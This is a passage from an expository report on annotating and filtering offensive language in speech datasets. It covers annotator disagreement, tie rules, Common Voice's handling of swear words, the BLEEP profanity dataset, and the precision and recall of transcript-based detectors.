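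*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still relies on the work of Sap and colleagues as evidence that moderation penalises dialect. Newer evidence, also from text, comes from *ModelCitizens* (2025), for which Suvarna, Chance and colleagues collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Half the ratings came from members of the group discussed and half from outsiders.

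Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts. Outsiders labelled posts toxic more often overall, but in posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. A language model wrote the posts and the conversation added around many of them, so the percentage may not hold for real conversation. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the members' labels as the standard.

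### Disagreement within a community

That recommendation works best if members of a group mostly agree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* suggests that they often don't, at least about reclaimed slurs. Its 21 annotators were Black, LGBTQ+ or women, and each judged 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

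Agreement between annotators did not exceed 0.33 on any question about the three slurs. It ranged from 0.05 to 0.18 on whether and how the writer had reclaimed the slur. One post mentioned "a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. The researchers recruited through organisations for people who work in AI, so the annotators do not represent their communities as a whole. One might have expected people with such similar professional backgrounds to agree more.

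The agreement scores in *ModelCitizens* were not much higher, ranging from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group. Suvarna and colleagues call this moderate, whereas *IYKYK* describes its own scores as low.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found a similar problem with African American English, which they call African American Language. Three native speakers, all with some training in linguistics or computational linguistics, judged texts from a large web collection used to train language models. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

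κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The speakers largely agreed on whether a text contained features of African American English (kappa 0.747) and on whether a native speaker had written it (0.619). They barely agreed on whether it would be appropriate for a language model to produce the text (0.188), and they agreed no more than chance would predict on whether the text reinforced stereotypes (−0.021).

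The last two figures are rough because they are based on an average of about 14 texts for each pair of annotators. If chance agreement were 50 per cent, a single changed answer would move a pair's kappa by about 0.14. Deas and colleagues also did not give detailed definitions because they wanted the annotators' personal views. With a written rule, the three might have agreed more.

Members of the same group can disagree about what is acceptable. Three native speakers can reliably advise a developer on what counts as their dialect, but they may have different opinions on what a model should be allowed to say. The developer still has to choose a rule and take responsibility for it.

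### Majority votes and ties

Most developers want one label per recording, and the simplest way to get it is a vote. According to *Web(er) of Hate*, dataset creators handled disagreements by simple majority in 48 datasets, by bringing in extra annotators in 27, by discarding disputed items in 9 and by holding meetings in 8.

Majority voting is good at removing individual mistakes. If each annotator has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless clip, and the mistakes are independent, a majority of three will wrongly flag only 2.8 per cent of harmless clips. But the mistakes are not independent if all three annotators misunderstand the same dialect. They can all flag the same harmless clip, and their agreement makes the wrong label look reliable.

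Annotators from a minority community are also likely to be outvoted. Black people made up 13 per cent of the larger group of annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes*. If a developer drew panels of three at random from a pool like that, fewer than 5 per cent of panels would have a Black majority.

Annotators often disagree about labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that they disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a collection of online posts. In a separate test set, annotators were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6 per cent of the disputed posts. If a developer removes hate speech but keeps offensive speech, the label chosen determines whether each of those posts stays in the data.

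When annotators' votes are tied, the label depends on the developer's rule. *MexHat* (2026), a collection of 1,378 Mexican Spanish video clips, gives a disputed clip the harsher label. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) presents hate speech datasets for African languages. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that ties are also labeled "hate" in five of those languages, including Somali and Yoruba. Luo and colleagues bring in another annotator instead.

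| Source of the labels | Annotators per item | How disagreements end |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | 3 | Majority vote, then discussion of flagged clips |
| Luo and colleagues | 4 | Another annotator reviews clips with an even split |
| *MexHat* | 2 | The harsher label wins |
| Muhammad and colleagues | 3 or 4 | "Hate" wins two-against-two ties in five languages |
| Suvarna and colleagues | 6 | The score from members of the group counts |

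If two annotators each wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless clips and the harsher label always wins, 19 per cent of harmless clips will be flagged. That is nearly seven times the rate when a majority of three annotators decides. *MexHat* uses its rule to get enough examples of each class. Like the tie rule for the Punjabi songs, it suits building a detector better than filtering training data.

### Keeping every label

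A developer can avoid some of these problems by keeping each annotator's answer. The maker of a talking toy might then remove any clip that at least one of five annotators flagged, while the maker of a speech recogniser might remove only clips that four or five flagged.

Goyal and colleagues released all 382,500 of their individual annotations. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators by how often they agree, to model their different perspectives. Sap and colleagues suggest that dataset makers also collect and report annotators' attitudes, perhaps with a short questionnaire.

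Keeping every label reduces annotators' privacy. In a team of three or four, a colleague could probably work out who gave which answers, especially if the dataset also lists the annotators' politics or sexuality. The developer also has to decide how many objections are enough to remove a clip. Keeping every label is still usually the better choice because, as with narrow categories, the developer can combine the answers later.

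### Community control

A community can at least expect annotators to understand its language. Luo and colleagues used 11 native Chinese annotators for their Mandarin recordings. *AfriHate* covers 15 African languages, and its authors include researchers at universities in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. But annotators who speak the language may still have to apply someone else's definition of objectionable content.

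Some communities want control of the recordings themselves. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018 as part of a project named Te Hiku, enough to build a speech recogniser. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) credits Te Hiku Media, a charitable Māori media organisation, with pioneering advances in speech technology for the language.

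Western ideas about open data created an expectation that others could use the recordings too, and the community had to take explicit steps to keep companies from getting them. The community set up its own data protocols and insisted that any technology built from the recordings directly and primarily benefit Māori people. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) sets out the broader principle that Māori laws and governance should apply to Māori data.

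This dispute was about ownership, but it matters for screening because a company with its own copy of the recordings can apply any word list it likes. A community that keeps control of them can write its own rules, or refuse to let anyone filter them at all.

A company and a community can also share the work. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project in which Google does not own the recordings and an Indigenous advisory committee advises on how to govern them. Indigenous staff collect the speech in person so that people feel comfortable talking naturally. An Indigenous-owned consultancy writes the prompts, and the team checks the recordings for cultural safety. Indigenous people help decide what this form of screening should catch.

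Community control has its own difficulties. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) describes a tension between keeping authority over language data and taking part in technology that could help revive a language. A committee may also disagree about slang or swearing, just as annotators do. Speakers of African American English are spread across many communities, and no single body could decide for all of them.

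### Asking the speaker

When people knowingly contribute recordings, the developer could use a short form to ask whether they were joking, quoting someone or using a word from their own community, and whether they would mind if the recording stayed in the dataset. Such answers might have settled several of the clips that Bell and colleagues left as "cannot say".

There is some evidence that this information would change the labels. *IYKYK* asked annotators to judge each post twice, first supposing that the writer belonged to the group and then that the writer did not. For two of the three slurs, annotators were generally less willing to report the post as hate speech when they imagined a member writing it.

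The speaker should not make the final decision, though, because someone who has harassed another person can claim to have been joking, and one speaker's consent does not cover the other people in a conversation. Questions about race or sexuality also need to be optional. With scraped recordings, the developer usually has no practical way to ask the speakers.

### The burden on annotators

Listening to abusive speech can distress annotators, and labeling it takes a long time. Luo and colleagues' 11 annotators spent about 900 hours on the task over six weeks, or roughly 80 hours each. The researchers warned them that they might hear uncomfortable material and let them stop at any time.

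Goyal and colleagues took more precautions. No more than 30 per cent of the comments they selected had a high score from an automatic toxicity detector. Raters had a chatroom where they could discuss the task and find support, and they knew that the researchers had grouped them by identity. The raters' employer said it paid at least the local minimum wage. Deas and colleagues paid $22.50 an hour and let annotators skip any text.

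Matching annotators to the group under discussion can make the burden less equal. The people who best understand an anti-Black slur are often those who have been called it, so a developer who follows the advice in *ModelCitizens* will ask Black annotators to read or hear a large share of the anti-Black abuse. In *IYKYK*, 54 people answered the first survey but only 21 completed the labelling. The others may have dropped out for many reasons, including lack of time. One annotator was uncomfortable judging posts that also contained slurs against other groups.

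Careful labelling is also hard to do at scale. *MuTox* has about 152,000 clips. At the pace of Bell and colleagues, having three annotators label each clip would take 3,800 to 5,700 hours in total, not counting any discussion.

Developers can save time by having software flag suspicious clips and sending only those to reviewers. But this makes each hour of listening worse for the reviewers, because abuse is far more common in the flagged clips than in the whole collection. Mixing in harmless clips, as Goyal and colleagues did with comments, makes the work easier to bear but uses up some of the time saved.

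## Limits on what contributors may record

A developer who collects new recordings can spare annotators some of the screening by limiting what contributors may say. But it is then harder to tell when the limits have excluded harmless speech. A developer who deletes recordings can listen to a sample of them and count how many were harmless, which is impossible for speech that was never recorded.

### How Common Voice screens its sentences

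Common Voice volunteers write or import sentences, review them and read them aloud, and the project has a check at each stage. Common Voice's *Community Playbook*, a guide for people who gather text, promises that the project will review and delete sentences that contain harmful content or break Mozilla's *Community Participation Guidelines*. Those guidelines are a code of conduct for members of Mozilla's communities, so they don't help much with a sentence that contains a swear word but attacks nobody.

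Two people must accept a sentence before it joins the collection, according to Common Voice's FAQ. Mozilla Foundation's *the new common voice sentence collector* tells reviewers to press "no" to reject a sentence that breaks the guidelines, or "skip" if unsure. Each language community can write its own guidelines. Maggs (2019), in *Discussion of new guidelines for uploaded sentence validation*, proposed a set that covered spelling, grammar and ease of speaking. It accepted slang, including "Are ya gonna hit 'em?", and had no test for offensiveness. This was a volunteer's proposal, not official policy, but a reviewer who followed it would have had no reason to reject a sentence just because it contained a swear word.

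Reviewers had rejected 3,924 English sentences by March 2026, about 0.2 per cent of the total, according to Mozilla's description of the dataset. This low rate is a poor measure of how strict they are, because most of the sentences come from Wikipedia and software can extract them in bulk. Some ways of adding text also bypass the automated cleaning and validation, according to Common Voice's developer documentation.

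In *Bad words words list for your languages*, a 2019 forum thread, a volunteer suggested screening the Wikipedia extracts with lists of forbidden words. Another volunteer found "asesinato" (murder) in the Spanish list. Screening with such a list would remove a lot of text about history from the extracts.

Volunteers make the last check when they see a sentence on the screen. Common Voice's *Contribution Guidelines* admit that community review is imperfect and ask volunteers to flag any sentence that "offends or upsets" them, a test that depends entirely on the reader's feelings.

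The same guidelines also exclude swearing as a side effect of other rules. Reviewers must reject a clip if the reader has added a word or taken several attempts to read one. They must therefore reject a clip in which a volunteer stumbles, mutters "shit" and starts again, even if nobody who hears it minds. Read speech would contain hardly any spontaneous swearing even if Mozilla had no rule against offensive language.

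Other organisations sometimes apply stricter rules. Effect Alpha, a platform that rewards people for Common Voice tasks, goes much further than Mozilla's guidelines. It tells its workers to avoid profanity and any reference to violence, hate or illegal activity, which would exclude a sentence like "The police arrested him for theft".

### The dispute over swear words

In 2017, Mozilla's instructions for writing sentences told contributors not to use offensive language and added that "we aren't collecting that kinda material". A contributor asked on the project's forum whether Mozilla didn't want such recordings at all or only wanted to avoid showing offensive sentences to volunteers. The contributor supported protecting volunteers, who came from many cultures and age groups, but not excluding the recordings altogether. The contributor argued that people would say whatever they liked to speech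 recognisers, including pornographic language, and would feel censored by software that worked well except on one kind of word. The contributor had also tested the rule by submitting sentences in which "cock" meant a rooster.

The 2019 thread raised similar issues. The volunteer who wanted the word lists pointed out that Common Voice had no parental advisory and might feature at a school event. Another replied that leaving out common words would bias the dataset and any model trained on it. Someone replying on the project's behalf confirmed that Mozilla didn't want offensive language on the site and added that people under 19 could not contribute at the time. That age limit weakens the argument about schools, although thousands of speakers have since reported being in their teens.

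Someone from the project later asked whether any study had measured how including or excluding offensive language affects a recogniser's error rate, and the objector knew of none. The objection is plausible, because a recogniser trained on very few examples of "fuck" may transcribe it as "duck". But developers often combine several datasets, so a model could learn the missing words from another one.

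In January 2020, a British contributor with family in Scotland gave an example of a word that no single list could handle. He said working-class people in England use "cunt" for a spiteful person of any gender, and that it can mean "friend" in Scotland or Australia but is an extremely offensive, misogynistic insult in America. He also said that, as a white man, he couldn't even type the n-word but wouldn't want to stop Black people from using it.

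A Mozilla representative answered that anyone should be able to record sentences without swear words, so that the site would suit most people. Another participant added that volunteers might be recording in public, and that a shy person who came across profanity might close the site and never return. The British contributor accepted this. The Mozilla representative said the project could consider an extra, opt-in set of sentences with offensive language, but the site had no way to offer one and other work came first that year.

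Keeping contributors comfortable is a strong reason to hide swear words from people who haven't asked to see them, especially when a project depends on unpaid volunteers. But it is not a reason to refuse recordings from adults who are happy to swear.

A contributor to the 2019 thread had already described how an opt-in might work. The project would mark sentences containing swear words and keep them in a separate set, hidden by default. Registered users could change a setting in their profile to see it. The setting would have to cover listening as well as recording, because other volunteers check the clips. Somebody would still have to decide which sentences belonged in the set, and people disagree about that too. But a wrong decision would do less harm, since volunteers who had opted in could still use the sentence.

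### What happens after a report

Common Voice's report button had little effect at first. In *Sentence & Clip Reporting Strategy*, a forum thread that began about a month after the button appeared, the team said that reports went into a database and triggered no automatic action. One volunteer described users who had recorded 50 or 100 clips of racist abuse in a row.

That volunteer suggested counting each report of a clip as a vote against it. If three people reported three different clips by the same user within a certain time, the site would quarantine the user's other clips. It would withdraw a sentence after five reports for the same reason. The team added the problem to its list of possible work for 2020. In the 2022 thread *Certain English Female Contributor Submitting False Data*, a contributor still believed that the button saved only the sentence and that the project did not use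 the resulting list.

In the January 2026 thread *CVSS. Is offensive lexicon strictly forbidden*, Bülent Özden, who had worked on the Turkish text, said he had written some sentences with everyday swear words that insulted nobody. Volunteers reported most of them, he said, but people recorded them all. In spontaneous speech, by contrast, he said a reported item leaves circulation and is lost. He was describing his own experience, and he called his wider views on the subject unofficial.

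Mozilla's documentation fits what he said about read speech. Each clip in the March 2026 release has a field for the number of reports its sentence received, which suggests that Mozilla keeps at least some clips of reported sentences. Another field shows whether a sentence is still in circulation, so the project can retire a sentence and keep its recordings. The download also includes clips that two reviewers rejected, in a separate subset.

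The playbook promises to delete harmful sentences, but some were still in the collection in March 2026, when MDC Curators' *Corpus de llenguatge ofensiu en català* (2026) gathered 770 Catalan sentences tagged as offensive. In September 2026, a contributor was still asking on the forum whether the project could remove a sentence from circulation at all.

The official description of the English spontaneous speech dataset doesn't mention offensive content or explain what a report does. *SpS. Questions and Problems in English Dataset*, a forum thread from March 2026, reproduces many rows from the English download, including an answer to a question that somebody had reported, probably because the question was in Japanese. Reporting a question therefore doesn't always remove the answers already recorded, though it may stop the site from showing the question again.

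Reports are also a poor guide to how much offensive speech a collection contains. In *No. Just no*, a contributor counted 2,800 reported clips among 8,396 in a download of the English data from mid-2026. More than 2,100 of the reports were for speech in the wrong language. Another contributor checked 240 reports in an older Turkish release and found that 38 per cent of the sentences deserved rejection, 40 per cent needed only a correction and 22 per cent had nothing wrong with them. If Mozilla had deleted all the sentences in that sample, more than six in ten deletions would have been unnecessary.

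### Polite questions and free answers

Common Voice's *Welcome to Spontaneous Speech* says that this branch of the project is for speech recognisers that must understand people speaking "unscripted and colloquially". The project's guidelines ask volunteers to speak as they would with a friend, and tell transcribers to write down slang exactly as it occurs. Swearing is part of colloquial speech, but the guidelines say that a question must not "use, or solicit, harmful or offensive language".

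These rules limit the questions but leave the answers largely unrestricted. A volunteer who calls a terrible train journey "a fucking nightmare" has followed the instruction to speak naturally. A transcriber should write the words down, but one who finds them upsetting might report the clip instead. Some rude answers end up in the dataset. One volunteer, asked about the assumptions people make about others, replied with the Japanese word for "idiot", and the clip is in the part of the English dataset meant for tuning models.

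Most of the questions volunteers answer give them little reason to swear. Mozilla's published samples include "What are the qualities of a good human being?" and a request to describe a visit to an ocean, lake or river. Volunteers may also swear less because they know they are being recorded. A rule that covers only the questions may therefore also remove much of the swearing from the answers.

The contributor who started the January 2026 thread wanted to ask Russian speakers to say five or six random offensive words. Speakers would first read the request aloud, so that transcribers would know the words weren't aimed at anyone. The request would still break the official rule because it solicits offensive language.

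Özden suggested a separate dataset with tagged words, which developers could choose to merge with the others. He noted that software for bleeping out swear words would need such a dataset. The contributor replied that Common Voice should help recognisers transcribe everything people say, and that a second model could then look for offensive words in the transcript. Both uses need recordings of people swearing, which volunteers could supply without exposing anyone who hadn't agreed to listen.

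### BLEEP

*BLEEP* (Kasthuri, 2026), short for Broadcast Language Elicitation and Evaluation for Profanity, is an existing dataset for which people were asked to swear. It contains 8,312 two-second clips from 86 adults, 49 in the United States and 37 in Britain. Kasthuri recruited them in June 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research. Each person recorded 20 profanities and 29 ordinary words that sound similar, such as "duck" for "fuck" and "beach" for "bitch". All but one of the ordinary words differ from a swear word by a single speech sound, which makes them a hard test for software that detects profanity.

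Participants said every word twice, first neutrally and then expressively. The instructions for the second reading were to speak "as in a TV or film scene, never shouted or directed at anyone". The session took about ten minutes.

Before recording, each participant had to tick seven separate statements. They confirmed that they:

1. were at least 18 and had understood the information sheet;
2. knew they would be saying profane words, were willing to do so, and could skip, stop or withdraw;
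3. consented to the processing of their voice as biometric data and its transfer to India, where the organiser is based, and to approved users;
4. granted a permanent, worldwide licence to use the recordings, while keeping the right to license them to others;
5. understood that the organiser might sell licences without paying them again;
6. accepted the risk that somebody might identify them;
7. agreed to the collection of demographic details and their disclosure to approved researchers and reviewers.

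Separate statements make contributors more likely to notice the commercial licence when they agree to swear. But all seven statements were compulsory, so nobody could take part in the research without accepting commercial use.

Participants could skip a word or stop early without affecting their pay, but hardly anyone seems to have skipped. The 86 participants made 8,421 recordings before quality checks, and would have made 8,428 if each had read all 49 words twice. This suggests that people who have agreed to swear will generally go through with it. It doesn't show that most adults would be comfortable saying these words, because people who disliked the idea had probably declined to take part.

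Access is restricted too. Researchers must apply as individuals, a person reviews each request, and the terms forbid voice cloning, trying to identify speakers, harassment and sharing the recordings. Speakers can ask for their recordings to be removed from a released version, though it may be hard to recover copies already downloaded.

Common Voice is much more open. It places its recordings in the public domain, and although its terms forbid identifying speakers or sharing the dataset elsewhere, its description of the English collection lists no ban on voice cloning. A volunteer might reasonably agree to read a sentence about kidneys on those terms but refuse to record obscenities. If Common Voice created an opt-in set of such recordings, stricter access rules would probably make more people willing to contribute.

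### What isolated words leave out

*BLEEP* suits the purposes Kasthuri lists, such as finding particular words in audio and testing how often software mistakes "sheet" for "shit". Kasthuri notes that it contains no connected speech, so it can't replace recordings of people swearing in conversation.

In conversation, a swear word runs into the words around it. Speakers may hurry through "fucking" in "I can't find my fucking keys" and drop the final "g", whereas someone reading the word from a screen is likely to pronounce it clearly. In every *BLEEP* clip, the word starts 200 milliseconds in and has no other words around it. A detector could do well on these clips and still miss the same word mid-sentence, or flag part of a longer word.

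The clips also contain no evidence of what the speaker means. Four of the participants listed Scottish English among their accents, but a listener can't tell from a recording of "cunt" on its own whether a Scottish speaker would be greeting a friend or insulting a stranger. Nor can a listener tell whether a speaker would be quoting someone or joking. All 3,384 clips of swear words are labelled "profanity", which is accurate but doesn't distinguish abuse from ordinary talk.

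Acting also changes the emotion. *BLEEP*'s participants were imagining a scene and knew what they were about to say, so they could plan their tone in a way that someone who has just hit a thumb with a hammer doesn't. The ban on shouting and on addressing anyone was considerate, but it excluded much of the anger that an abuse detector needs to recognise.

*BLEEP* also has nearly equal numbers of recordings of each word, whereas a few words account for most swearing in conversation. It leaves out "bloody", one of the three most common swear words in Love's British recordings, although 37 of the speakers live in Britain. It has no racial slurs either, so it can't be used to test whether a detector recognises them, let alone whether it can tell a reclaimed slur from a hostile one.

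An opt-in version of Common Voice's spontaneous speech could fill some of these gaps. Adults could answer questions that invite strong feelings, such as "What is the worst thing that has happened to you at work?", without being told to swear or to avoid swearing. Consent would need to work differently from *BLEEP*'s, because nobody can list in advance the words a free answer will contain. Speakers could listen to each recording before deciding whether to submit it, although some would probably delete their most natural swearing.

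## Finding objectionable words through transcripts

Unscripted answers and recordings copied from the internet need screening after they are made, and most collections are too large to listen to in full. Many developers therefore use a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes each recording and a second program checks the text. This lets them reuse detectors built for written comments. The drawback is that the second program receives only the transcript.

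### One sentence through a cascade

Suppose that the presenter of a children's video holds up a toy and says "we have a little beach towel". A cascade might process the recording like this:

1. The speech recogniser turns the sound into text. It gets one vowel wrong and writes "we have a little bitch towel".
2. Other software normalises the text, usually by making everything lower case and removing punctuation, so that "Bitch!" and "bitch" count as the same word.
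3. A detector checks the text. A word list looks for forbidden terms and finds one. A trained text classifier would instead give the whole sentence a score, typically between 0 and 1.
4. The software compares the score with a threshold that the developer has chosen, such as 0.8. With a word list, a single match is usually enough.
5. The developer deletes the flagged clip, masks the word or asks somebody to listen.

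Normalising the text can change the result. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones et al., 2024) tested an existing classifier on old books and newspapers and found that it tended to give higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters. The classifier was also sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

### ETOX, a word list

ETOX is a detector from Meta that covers 200 languages. Its word lists come from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a paper on machine translation. Human translators produced most of them from an English list. The lists contain profanities, common insults, pornographic terms, terms used in hate speech and bullying, and some names for body parts.

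ETOX labels a sentence toxic if it contains an entry from its word list as a whole word, with a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the sentence on each side. The entry "ass" doesn't match "bass" or "assistant", as Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*. Anyone can look up which word caused a flag, which is harder with a trained classifier.

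However, whole-word matching can't tell one meaning of a word from another. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all referring to female dogs or other animals. In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023), a native speaker checked Spanish translations of speech and found that "vegas", "rule" and "homo" had been wrongly flagged.

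The *MuTox* researchers ran ETOX on Whisper transcripts of their labelled clips. ETOX found more than 80 per cent of the profanity, but its recall was below 20 per cent for hate speech and for physical violence or bullying, according to the preprint. A few dozen words cover most swearing, but people can threaten or demean others without using any particular words.

Across all categories of English toxicity, ETOX had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.31, meaning that six in ten of the clips it flagged were harmless and it missed about seven in ten of the toxic ones. According to *MuTox*, the mild insults "stupid" and "fool" produced many flags, most of them wrong, while flags for variations of "fuck" and "shit" were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Deleting "stupid" and "fool" from the list would probably help.

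ETOX also had high precision on slurs. But *MuTox* counts a slur as toxic whoever says it, so this doesn't mean that ETOX can recognise a quotation or a reclaimed slur.

The same list can be much more precise on other material. Costa-jussà and colleagues had native speakers check every sentence that ETOX flagged in a large set of machine translations. All 1,827 flags in Spanish were correct, whereas precision on Spanish speech in *MuTox* was only 0.41. The translated sentences came from templates such as "I am a disabled parent", so a listed insult was nearly always a real mistranslation. A developer can't assume that precision measured on one kind of text will hold for casual conversation.

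### Detoxify, a trained classifier

Detoxify learned from examples instead of using a list. Laura Hanu and colleagues at Unitary, a content moderation company, trained Detoxify's three versions on comments from Wikipedia and from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. Up to ten people had rated each comment, and "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone somewhat likely to leave the discussion. The multilingual version covers seven languages, according to *unbiased toxic roberta*, Unitary's description of one version.

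Because the classifier scores whole sentences, it can flag one that contains no swear words. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports a toxicity score of 91.41 per cent for "Women are not as smart as men". But individual words still strongly affect the score. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70 per cent, but only 0.05 per cent without "stupid".

Any threshold low enough to catch the sexist sentence also catches the complaint about the essay, and a threshold of 95 per cent flags only the complaint. Unitary warns that swearing will probably lead to a toxic label even when the writer is joking or being self-deprecating, and that this could disadvantage minority groups.

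Discourse, which makes forum software, added Detoxify with an adjustable threshold and found that it worked well for sites that tolerate no toxicity but flagged too much in more relaxed communities. Casual speech is probably more like the conversation in those relaxed communities.

On the *MuTox* test clips, Detoxify had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.71 in both English and Spanish. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

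However, the researchers had used Detoxify's own scores to find likely toxic clips, so the sample was not representative of speech. It contains unusually many harmless clips that Detoxify scores highly, which lowers the AUC, and probably too few toxic clips that Detoxify misses, which raises it. The results don't show which effect is larger.

### When recognisers add swear words

The beach towel is a real example from Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar's *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022). They collected 7,013 videos from popular children's YouTube channels and compared transcripts from Amazon Transcribe with YouTube's automatic captions, which Google's software produces.

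To find unsuitable words, researchers combined a published list of more than 1,300 offensive terms with 76 taboo words that a field study had recorded children using. They then removed nationalities, religious terms and every word that occurred five or more times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar family films. This left 1,301 words, some of which can still be innocent depending on context. "Ho", for example, can be an insult or part of Santa Claus's laugh.

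The researchers therefore picked out 16 words that are plainly unsuitable for children. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of these words in at least one transcript. For the same videos, Amazon's transcripts contained 813 such words and Google's contained 57, so a developer using Amazon's would have counted 14 times as many.

Two people then listened to 100 randomly chosen passages in which a transcript contained "shit", "fuck", "crap", "rape" or "ass". None of these words was in the audio. The speakers had said words like "crab", "craft", "duck", "fluffy" and "brave". Likely causes of the errors included background music, songs, baby talk, and speakers who were children or had learned English as a second language.

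Amazon's software gave many of the false swear words high confidence scores, so discarding uncertain words would not have removed them. Ramesh and colleagues also hid each false word and had a language model choose a replacement from similar words. The best model's first choice was right for 25 per cent of the Amazon errors and 28 per cent of the YouTube errors. Language models of that period were trained mostly on writing for adults, and one of them, BERT, rated "porn" more likely than "corn" to complete "I love".

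These recognisers are several years old, and their successors may well make fewer such errors. Only repeating the test on children's videos could show how many fewer. Other evidence shows that the problem still existed in 2025.

In March of that year, an Apple service transcribed a Scottish garage's voicemail inviting a customer to an event. BBC News' *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail* reports that the transcript asked whether she had "been able to have sex" and then insulted her. The caller had mentioned the "sixth" of March, which the service may have mistaken for "sex". Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology, said that the phone line, the background noise and the caller's scripted delivery made the message hard to transcribe. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

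Recognisers can also produce words when nobody is speaking. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of noise, silence and other non-speech audio. It wrote text for 40.3 per cent of them. Most of the text was harmless, such as "thank you" and "thanks for watching", which Whisper presumably learned from video subtitles. It also produced some obscenities, including a sentence with two forms of "fuck".

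How often a recogniser invents text depends on the recogniser and the sounds it is given. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that the same version of Whisper invented text for 99.97 per cent of a collection of city noises, while a different recogniser did so for 13.52 per cent. Invented text is much rarer in recordings of people talking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts contained invented content, and that about 38 per cent of that content was potentially harmful or misleading.

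Repeated or invented text in transcripts is fairly easy to prevent. Barański and colleagues added noises to recordings of speech and found such text in about a fifth of the transcripts. When they used a program called SileroVAD to cut out the parts without speech before transcription, the share fell to 0.2 per cent.

### When recognisers hide them

Transcription errors can also hide swearing. If the recogniser writes "duck" for "fuck", or leaves the word out, a word list will miss it. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) examined casual speech by young British men and found that errors made up around 10 per cent of the transcripts. About 60 per cent of the errors were wrong words and just under 40 per cent were missing words, often where the speaker had pronounced something indistinctly. The study was not about swearing, but a recogniser could easily make the same errors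 with a hurried "fucking" in the middle of a sentence.

The losses at each stage compound. If a recogniser transcribes 90 per cent of swear words correctly and the list contains 80 per cent of those, the cascade finds only 72 per cent of the swearing. Anyone who tests the list on perfect transcripts will overestimate how well the cascade works.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of the speech flagged by a fairly accurate detector can be acceptable, because acceptable speech is so much more common. In a collection of 1,000 hours, for example, 2 per cent of the speech, or 20 hours, might be objectionable. A detector with a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent would correctly flag 16 of those hours, but would also flag 49 of the 980 acceptable hours. About three quarters of the 65 flagged hours would therefore be acceptable.

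The children's videos are an extreme case. They contain hardly any swearing, so almost every swear word in the transcripts had to be an error.

A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more objectionable speech. The table compares the same detector at three thresholds. The rates for the low and high thresholds are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Objectionable hours flagged | Objectionable hours missed | Acceptable hours flagged | Share of flagged speech that is acceptable |
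|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 15% | 19 | 1 | 147 | 89% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 16 | 4 | 49 | 75% |
| High | 50% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 49% |

Moving from the medium to the high threshold keeps 39 more hours of acceptable speech but also leaves six more hours of objectionable speech in the collection. A company building a speech recogniser might accept that, since its product needs to recognise swearing anyway, while a maker of talking toys might prefer the low threshold even though it discards 147 hours of acceptable speech.

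It is hard to reduce false positives and false negatives at the same time. For 90 per cent of flags to be correct at 80 per cent recall, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.2 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, results from test collections can mislead. About 16 per cent of the English clips in *MuTox* are toxic, because the researchers sought out toxic speech. In a collection with that much objectionable speech, about three in four clips flagged at the medium threshold would be objectionable, instead of one in four, although the detector would be no better.

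ETOX's English results imply a false positive rate of about 9 per cent. With that rate and its recall of 31 per cent, only about 6 per cent of the recordings it flagged would be toxic in a collection where 2 per cent of the speech was toxic. The real figure would probably be higher, since many of the harmless clips in *MuTox* were included because they looked suspicious. Even so, a developer who deleted everything ETOX flagged would lose mostly harmless recordings.

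*Detecting Sensitive Content in Spoken Language* (Tripathi, Dhamodharaswamy and colleagues) describes how Amazon researchers dealt with this in 2019 for requests to a voice assistant. They wanted a precision well above 90 per cent, because sensitive requests were rare and false alarms would spoil many ordinary conversations. They had people check samples of the results at different thresholds, then chose a threshold that was precise enough. In the final test, they checked at least 1,100 flagged requests for each model, and about 97 per cent of one model's flags were right.

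They did not measure recall, because they would have had to read a huge number of unflagged requests to find the few that the models had missed. Recordings pose the same problem. At the medium threshold, 935 hours are unflagged and 4 of those are objectionable, so someone listening to ten unflagged hours would expect to hear less than three minutes of objectionable speech, which is enough to reveal a very bad detector but too little to compare two good ones.

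### Languages with poor lists or recognisers

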